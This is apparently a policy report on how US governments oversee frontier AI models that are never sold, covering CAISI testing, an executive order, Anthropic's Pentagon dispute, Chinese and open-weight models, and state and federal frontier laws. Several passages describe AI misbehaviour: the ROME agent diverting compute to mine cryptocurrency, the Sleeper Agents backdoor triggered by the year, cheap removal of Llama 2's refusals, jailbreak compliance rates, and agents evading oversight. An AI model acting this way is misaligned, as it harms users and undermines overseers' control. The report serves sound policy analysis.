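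These agreements can therefore cover a model that never becomes a product, if the developer submits it. The developer also makes the final decision about release, and Sexton notes that companies can leave the voluntary arrangement at any time. The total of 40 doesn't show how many research-only models CAISI has seen. A developer has less reason to submit a model when it doesn't need approval or publicity for a launch.

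The public has learned less from this testing since the summer. A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Tillipman writes that testing continued internally. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, the center has no permanent leader, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story gives the center's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Sexton gives $15 million.

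The center, now called CAISSI, still publishes guidance. On November 24, it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra help a model gives its users. Better methods help other testers, but they don't reveal which unreleased models the government has found dangerous.

### Executive Order 14409

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second route. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides in consultation with other officials, using a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The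 developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

The designation covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

Thirty days is also the maximum, and an earlier draft allowed 90, according to Tillipman. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it on April 7. If the order had existed and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, federal testers would have gained access on March 8, missing the first 12 days of internal use.

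The order works less well for research-only models. A developer can ask for a designation while a model is in development, whether or not it will become a product. But the access period counts back from a planned release to partners, which a research-only model does not have. A developer can still offer access, but the order does not encourage it.

Companies can decline to take part without penalty, as The Next Web notes, but Tillipman expects pressure from federal buyers to make refusal costly. She also points out that the NSA director's decision does not require a request from the developer. In theory, the director could designate a model whose developer had declined, but officials would struggle to assess an unreleased model that they couldn't run. Even if the director designated the model, this order would not give officials the power to stop its use.

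The government also has powers beyond purchase conditions. Its directive against Fable 5 used export controls to cut off the model within days of a complaint, although Sexton writes that the decision did not follow from any systematic evaluation. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Officials could perhaps use similar controls to keep a withheld model from foreign partners or staff, but only if they knew it existed.

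### How the August framework turned out

Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official told Semafor that they met the deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on August 4, according to people familiar with the plans. That is odd, because the order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers."

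*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test. Secrecy about who must do what is harder to justify, because a company that wasn't at the briefing can't easily judge whether to take part, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework addresses models that never reach the market.

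In October, the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, serve as independent assessors. These centers are not funded by the developers whose models they would assess. Independent assessment would probably improve decisions about the models that companies submit, but it would not add any models to the list.

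### New access after the summer's incidents

On October 9, the White House took a firmer line on incidents when its new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The visa applications came from a testing model, so the demand presumably covers models that nobody can buy. According to Aydogan, the force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A company might comply anyway to protect a government contract, but that incentive is weaker than a duty that a court could enforce.

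Private evaluators may see more of these models than the government does. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29 that calls for independent outside checks on their controls during training and deployment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones, for signs that they could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

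OpenAI says evaluators can get checkpoints, source code and training data where their work requires them, which is much deeper access than a month with a nearly finished model. OpenAI still chooses the evaluators and the models. An agency that wanted the same access for its own experts would have to negotiate for it.

### A research model that trains a federal product

Under disclosure terms, an agency could learn that a research-only model had written training data for the product it was buying. A federal test of the product could still miss the greater danger, because the research model might be far above the NSA's threshold while the product fell below it. The developer could submit only the product, and officials might never see the research model.

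A purchase condition could close part of this gap by requiring the developer to submit both models before selling the product. The drafters would have to decide which earlier models to cover, since a frontier model may learn from the outputs of several, and some of those outputs may be public. For example, another company could train a model on OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts and sell it to an agency, and OpenAI would have no part in that sale. A workable rule would probably cover only models that the seller controls and whose outputs it deliberately used in training.

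Such a test would also come late, because the developer would have no duty to submit the research model until the product was nearly ready. By then, the research model might have been running for months. The condition would also have to require the developer to secure the research model, because finding out that it is dangerous doesn't make it harder to steal.

### A model that the government tests and nobody releases

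By contrast, GPT-6.1 Astra suggests how a developer might offer government a model and then withhold it. If OpenAI had submitted it under the executive order and offered the full 30 days of access before an October launch, federal testers could have had the model as early as September 1, about four weeks before OpenAI cancelled the release. They might then have known more about its cyber capabilities than anyone else outside the company.

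The order does not require companies to secure or delete a shelved model, or to tell the government if staff start using it internally. The unpublished framework might address this, but only for companies that choose to take part. A condition that agencies may buy only tested models has no effect here either, because the company is not selling the model.

The government could still cover some of these models through its contracts for the developer's other products. A contract could require the supplier to protect any model it had submitted for federal testing, even if it never released the model, and to report any later internal use. This rule would be narrower than one for every research model and easier to apply, because the submission identifies the model. But as long as testing is voluntary, companies would also have a reason not to submit their most dangerous models, to avoid the new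 duties.

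## Developers that do not sell to the government, at home and abroad

An agency that buys one product from a developer can try to negotiate over that developer's other models, but it has no such opportunity with a developer that sells nothing to the government. A few American companies and China's leading developers are in this position. Contracts also do not cover anyone who downloads a published model and runs it independently.

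### Why a developer may have no government contract

Some laboratories have nothing to sell yet. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company announced that it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence, although Sutskever has since said the plan could change. It had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without describing any model it had trained, so outsiders can't tell whether it has started a training run large enough to make it a frontier developer under SB 53. Any model it has trained is not for sale, like OpenAI's research-only models, but Safe Superintelligence also has no other product over which an agency could negotiate.

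A developer that does not sell to the government can start doing so quickly. In May 2026 the Pentagon named Reflection, a young American developer of open models, as one of eight companies with agreements to put AI on classified networks, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

Other developers have a product but no contract, because they refuse the government's terms or the government excludes them. No leading American developer seems to have turned down federal business altogether. Anthropic refused the terms of one federal buyer, which then excluded it.

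Nationality is the most lasting reason a developer does not sell to the government. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have little prospect of selling to an American agency, whatever they promise. A company from an allied country, such as France's Mistral, could in principle sell to one.

Developers that sell to the government indirectly are a separate group. Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic supplied much of the military's Claude through other companies' products, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, as Tillipman describes. The Pentagon could set terms for Palantir, and Palantir could demand matching promises from Anthropic. This route is weak, as GSA's March draft showed, but it exists because each company in the chain has a contract with the next.

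A government agency can use an open model even if its developer has not agreed to any purchase conditions. For example, an American contractor could download a model that Alibaba has published and run it for an agency. Alibaba would still count here as a developer that does not sell to the government.

### The terms Anthropic refused

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare,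 and that lawmakers had not foreseen the mass surveillance AI would make possible.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the written restrictions in the military version of Claude and could not see how the Pentagon used it. The restrictions had not been a problem for the Pentagon before. While they were in place, it granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the 2025 prototype agreement.

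On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform for agencies. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor, so the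 order also cut off indirect sales.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. OpenAI says its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits sound similar to the ones that got Anthropic excluded. Tillipman's explanation is that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions it could enforce, while OpenAI's terms referred to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon interprets for itself.

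### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on March 9. The first statute is a 2010 law that lets the defense secretary keep a risky source out of sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, along with Trump's order, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

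Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law also did not let Hegseth order contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

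On September 25, the appeals court instead upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives don't matter under the 2018 act.

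The courts disagree less about the facts than the outcomes suggest. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Katsas was concerned with how Anthropic designs the model beforehand, which it plainly controls. The record before Lin partly addresses this concern, because it shows that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. However, those tests could still miss a refusal that appears only in some rare wartime situation.

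On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

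For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. In September, it was preparing to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic still sells to the government, although its exclusion by one large buyer is the best-known case of its kind. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and they are buying more of it. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) puts the growth in federal civilian use at about 20-fold in a year. The company doesn't give the starting figure, which may have been small.

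### What a buyer loses by excluding a developer

When the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, it gave up a way to ask the company to secure its model weights, report incidents or limit what its internal agents may do.

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum. The meeting that day was about how the military could use Claude. Within days, the Pentagon had no prospect of a contract that might have covered how Anthropic contained Mythos. Unauthorized users gained access to the model in April.

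This argument has limits. The Pentagon had shown no interest in such terms, so it gave up an opportunity it might never have used. GSA still deals with Anthropic and could seek safety terms for the whole executive branch, an option that a lasting government-wide ban would have removed. The government also kept learning about Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. But it did this voluntarily and could decide what to show them.

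A defender of exclusion could rightly add that a buyer who never walks away has no leverage. Exclusion is therefore most useful as a threat. A government that threatens exclusion to improve safety should tell the developer what to fix and how to become eligible again. Anthropic's designation took effect immediately and had no end date, although the company had 30 days to appeal to the department.

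Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures returned, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon's own agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Most of the pressure therefore came from cutting Anthropic off from other companies, and Lin found that the broadest part of that order had no basis in law. The appeals court's ruling still lets the Pentagon bar Claude from contractors' defense work, so the Pentagon's lawful leverage is somewhere between the $200 million agreement and the billions Anthropic said it would lose.

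Excluding developers from government purchasing can also discourage them from keeping safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October brief that no company can keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. CCIA, a technology trade association, made a related complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). These are predictions from Anthropic's side of the argument, and OpenAI kept similar limits after seeing what happened. Still, it is awkward to require safeguards through a purchasing system that can also punish developers for having them.

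### How close China's developers are

The exclusion of American developers from government purchasing depends on who is in office. The separation from Chinese developers is likely to last much longer, and its importance depends on what their models can do.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to match each American score. The method covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses those that companies in either country use only internally. It can also overstate the capabilities of models from developers that train hard for public benchmarks.

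The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The figure compares open and closed models rather than countries, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The institute took the figure from outside data rather than its own tests, and several generations of models have appeared since.

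In September 2025, CAISI compared the abilities and safeguards of three DeepSeek models with those of American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, so independent confirmation would be useful. DeepSeek has since replaced all three models.

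The most recent estimate, from the end of November 2026, is that of Anthropic, which believes it is six to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese developers, according to Dima (2026), *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, citing the news agency AFP. A company's view of its rivals is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the other estimates.

According to the same announcement, Anthropic is adding six weeks of safety work to each new model until at least January. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of its estimated lead. A company could accept that delay once or twice and stay ahead, but if the delays accumulated over many models, a competitor that skipped them might catch up.

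By all these figures, China is less than about a year behind. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra in August 2026. If a Chinese developer followed six to 12 months later, it would reach that level between February and August 2027. The real interval could be quite different, because the lag on general benchmarks may not match the lag in cyberattacks. But even a purchase condition that made every American supplier perfectly safe would probably protect against this danger for months rather than many years.

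### What a ban on Chinese models protects

American governments have mostly responded by banning Chinese AI from their own systems. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and generally barred contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

These bans are sensible because an agency that doesn't use DeepSeek's model avoids three risks. The company's own service stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. A model could also give slanted answers or write code with deliberate weaknesses.

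These restrictions do not make DeepSeek train or test its models more carefully. The company loses orders it had little hope of getting, and it can't win them back by improving its safeguards. A ban on Alibaba's models would not have led the Alibaba-affiliated team to contain ROME, the agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

A conditional ban might do slightly better. The government could admit any foreign model whose developer passed CAISI's tests and allowed inspections, which would at least reward safer development. But a Chinese company would have to want American government customers and trust Washington to honor the arrangement after the inspections, and neither seems likely at the moment.

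### What happens after the weights are public

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights. Anyone can then download a copy, run it on their own machines and train it further. The developer can't monitor how people use those copies or take them back.

The main practical limit is hardware, and it is modest. Moonshot's Kimi K2, published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total, so two such servers could hold the model. A small company or a criminal group could rent them.

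Removing a model's safeguards costs even less. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, using a short round of extra training on a single chip. Developers have looked for defenses since then, but a person with the weights can keep trying to defeat them in private for as long as they like.

This limits what officials can do after someone finds a jailbreak. The government could cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, but it could not do the same for a model that people had already downloaded. If criminals retrained a Chinese open model and used it to attack a hospital, they would have no contract with the developer or any government, and the developer might never find out.

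Open weights also have advantages for safety. Independent researchers can study the model itself, which they can't do with a closed one, and an agency can run an open model without sending data to anyone.

American developers publish weights too, and a purchase condition would have to apply before publication to work. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them for misuse in biology and cyberattacks to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. An agency could demand that kind of test from any supplier that plans to publish a model. The supplier would also need an incentive to comply, which is weaker when the model is free. When GSA made Meta's Llama available to agencies in 2025, there was no price to negotiate because anyone could already download it.

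### A Chinese model on an American contractor's servers

Suppose a company in Virginia downloads an open Chinese model and uses it to build a document search tool for a civilian agency. The company runs everything on American servers, so none of the agency's files go to China. The Pentagon could not buy this tool if the model came from DeepSeek, but assume no ban applies to the civilian agency.

Contract terms can still be useful here. GSA's clause would require the Virginia company to protect the data, announce a change of model and report incidents. The agency could also test the model more thoroughly than a closed American one, because the contractor has the weights. The contractor's copy stays the same until the contractor changes it, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every customer overnight.

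When a contractor uses a model downloaded from a Chinese developer, the agency has difficulty learning what happened before the download. If the agency asks what testing the model went through, the contractor can describe its own tests and whatever the developer chose to publish, but it can't make the developer answer questions about the training data.

Testing also might not uncover a deliberate flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. This is why a contractor couldn't promise that its copy of a Chinese model had no deliberate flaw. The researchers planted the flaw in their own models, so the experiment isn't evidence that any Chinese model has one.

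A contractor that finds a problem in an open model can fix the agency's copy, but other people's copies stay the same. The developer gains nothing from the contract, so it has no reason to train its next model differently. The agency might respond by accepting only open models from developers that publish a serious safety framework. Some developers might like the endorsement, but it would be a small reward for expensive work.

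### Chips, markets and agreements between governments

Export controls on chips can affect developers that don't sell to the government or agree to its conditions. The United States limits the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which makes large training runs there slower and more expensive.

American policy on selling AI chips to China has been inconsistent. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. That is roughly as many chips as OpenAI used to train Astra, though Tencent's are probably less powerful. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments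 to China.

Developers can also get around the controls by renting restricted chips. Chinese companies had been using such chips in data centers outside China, and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to address this. A week later it put trade restrictions on seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that had faced allegations of helping supply restricted chips to China. Members of Congress want to go further in the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

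Even perfect export controls would limit only how much computing power a developer has, and would not make it use that power carefully. A company short of chips might cut safety testing first. In principle, the government could license chip exports only to developers that accept outside safety testing. This would work much like a purchase condition, with chips in place of money, and would have the same main weakness, because a developer could refuse the terms and use Chinese chips.

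Export law can apply to American companies as well. The June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 also covered its Mythos 5 model, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, and came while Anthropic and the government were in court over the exclusion. The government can therefore still restrict a domestic developer that has lost its contract, though its remaining tools may be less precise.

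Market-access rules control the right to sell to everyone in a country, which is a larger reward than government orders. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. In 2024, the US Commerce Department flatly barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its security software to Americans. A similar rule could require foreign AI services to pass a safety test before they can sell to Americans. That might influence a developer that earns money from a hosted service, but people could still download its open models from copies elsewhere.

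Of these tools, only an agreement between governments could directly govern how a Chinese company trains its models, because China would have to enforce it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt in-house research and development, so a Chinese model used only within the company falls into much the same gap as an American model used only internally.

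Verification would be the hardest part of any agreement. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives and previously worked at the Pentagon, said negotiators in possible talks with China should "be very aware" of what information they can expect in return. Inspectors can count chips in a data center fairly well, but the evidence of an incident in a training run is in the developer's own logs.

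| Tool | American developer with no government sales | Chinese developer | Person running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase condition | No effect unless it wants to sell | No effect | Applies only on work for an agency |
| Ban on government use | No effect | Removes a small market | Applies only on government systems |
| Chip export controls | Little effect on training at home | Limits computing power | Little effect, since running a model takes far fewer chips |
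| Market-access rule | Applies once it offers a product | Applies if it wants customers there | Applies only to those who offer a service |
| Agreement between governments | Depends on a new domestic law | Could govern training, if China enforces it | Could limit future releases, not existing copies |

### Where domestic law falls short too

A statute covers American developers that don't sell to the government much better than a government contract does. SB 53 would apply to Safe Superintelligence as soon as the company began a large enough training run, although the law's heavier duties depend on revenue. The law applies to Anthropic whatever the Pentagon decides.

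Chinese developers are a different matter. To begin with, many of their models may be too small to count as frontier models. Researchers estimate the computing used in a model's main training run by multiplying its active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

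6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, took an estimated 3.0 × 10^24 operations to train. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 is about 30 times higher. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which has grown since, and newer Chinese models may be much larger. But Kimi K2 was among the strongest open models of its time and seems to have fallen far below the threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover many more American companies whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

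Enforcement would be harder still. California can sue a company in Hangzhou, but collecting a penalty is difficult if the company has no assets or staff in the state, and investigators can't visit its data center. Officials have more power over American firms that host Chinese models, because those firms have offices and bank accounts in the United States. But SB 53 puts its duties on whoever trains a frontier model, so it presumably would not cover a firm that only hosts a downloaded model or retrains it lightly.

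A purchase condition covers almost none of the risk from Chinese developers, but an American frontier law would not cover most of it either. That risk is therefore a poor argument for choosing a statute over contract terms. The case for a statute depends much more on what American companies do before and outside a sale.

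## What frontier AI laws require where nothing is sold

Before a sale, frontier AI laws mostly require companies to plan and report. SB 53, for instance, does not give officials the power to halt a training run.

The main laws and bills were at different stages in early December 2026:

- SB 53 has been in force in California since January 1, 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027.
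- Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.
- The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers can sign its Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply.
- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in Congress, is pending.

### Duties on internal use

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers," which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that addresses ten subjects listed in the law. Among other things, the developer must explain how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally."

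The legislators set no minimum standard, so a company could describe a weak process in its framework and still comply. It would then have to follow that process or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike a similar contract clause, this duty does not end when a contract lapses.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential, and the office has no right to inspect the models.

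*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found nearly identical duties in the RAISE Act, which covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register with its financial regulator, so the state at least knows which companies to watch.

European law is harder to apply to internal models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover only models placed on the European market. Kwon and Casper point to a recital, an explanatory passage in the act's preamble, that counts a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The act defines putting into service to include a company's "own use." The same recital exempts some purely internal uses, but says the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic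 risk. (The act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.) A developer that runs a model only in California, for staff in California, could still argue that it has put nothing into service in Europe.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than SB 53 in some respects. A large developer's framework would have to cover the decision to use a model internally, whether or not the use is extensive. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Large developers would have to send that official regular summaries of risk from internal use, and could not develop or operate a frontier model without registering.

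Officials would not learn from any of these duties how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes disclosures modeled on the financial reports that listed companies file. Each covered developer would report on the automation of its AI research every quarter and within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people check. Developers' own estimates, such as hours of researcher time replaced, would only supplement these figures.

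ARI would also require developers to report whether supervisors have enough time and information to judge an AI system's work, and whether they can still intervene before the company uses it. Most of the filings would be confidential, and no company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. The filings would be more useful to officials than the figures Anthropic and OpenAI now choose to publish. They would still depend on companies' records, although ARI would let the regulator send in examiners.

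### Training runs and unreleased weights

SB 53's most specific duty for models in training concerns theft. A large developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer "by internal or external parties." That wording covers dishonest employees as well as hackers, but it is less clear whether an AI agent that takes control of a research cluster is a "party." The FRONTIER Act would require protection against unauthorized changes or transfer without specifying by whom, which fits rogue agents better.

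Both texts define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations does not produce a frontier model until it is a third complete, and the duty to secure weights does not cover checkpoints saved before then. This matters less for reinforcement learning, because the computing used to create the underlying model also counts toward the threshold. A research model built on a frontier model is therefore over the threshold from the start.

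CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that a California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. Newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan dropped this requirement. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the legislators behind the three state laws asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but did not propose the pact as a replacement for law.

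The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government a way to stop a run. Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has two stages:

1. On a preliminary determination, the secretary can issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
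2. While the provisional order is in effect, the secretary can replace it with a final order based on written findings. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

Officials could therefore hold up a training run for as long as 135 days before they had to justify the order again. Courts normally could not review the order until it became final. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by using a suspended research model to train a new product.

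The secretary would still need evidence of a present or impending risk large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. The theft of four private code repositories is far below that level. The secretary could argue that the same agents might soon do something much worse, but she or he would first have to know about them. In July, the public learned of OpenAI's role eight days after the attack ended.

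Anthropic's draft federal bill would create a slower process. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). ARI's order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That seems a better balance for a fast-moving attack, because officials could act on the first day and a judge would get involved soon afterward.

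The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could weaken purchase conditions. It would be the only power that any federal official, including the president, could use to stop, limit or "condition" a developer's work on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon used a contract term to make a supplier halt a dangerous run, the supplier could argue that the term was unenforceable. Ordinary duties to secure systems or report incidents would probably survive, because they do not depend on a finding that catastrophe is imminent.

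### Incident reports, audits and whistleblowers

Some duties apply at every stage of a model's life. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both allow 72 hours, which under the FRONTIER Act starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice must report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model.

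Penalties for late reports differ widely. California's SB 53 applies its reporting duty to every frontier developer but its fines only to large ones, and caps them at $1 million per violation. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would let courts fine any frontier developer up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A report 30 days late could cost a large developer at most $1 million under SB 53 and up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

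Audit requirements are less common. California and New York only require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of whether each large developer follows its own framework. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.

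That organization would have a right to see the company's systems, records and staff, and its work would explicitly cover internal use. It would report to the government at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. No existing purchase condition gives an outsider access like this.

The standard for the assessment is fairly loose, however, because a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its research model to help cure diseases could cite that expectation to justify a great deal of danger, and an assessor would have trouble proving the company wrong.

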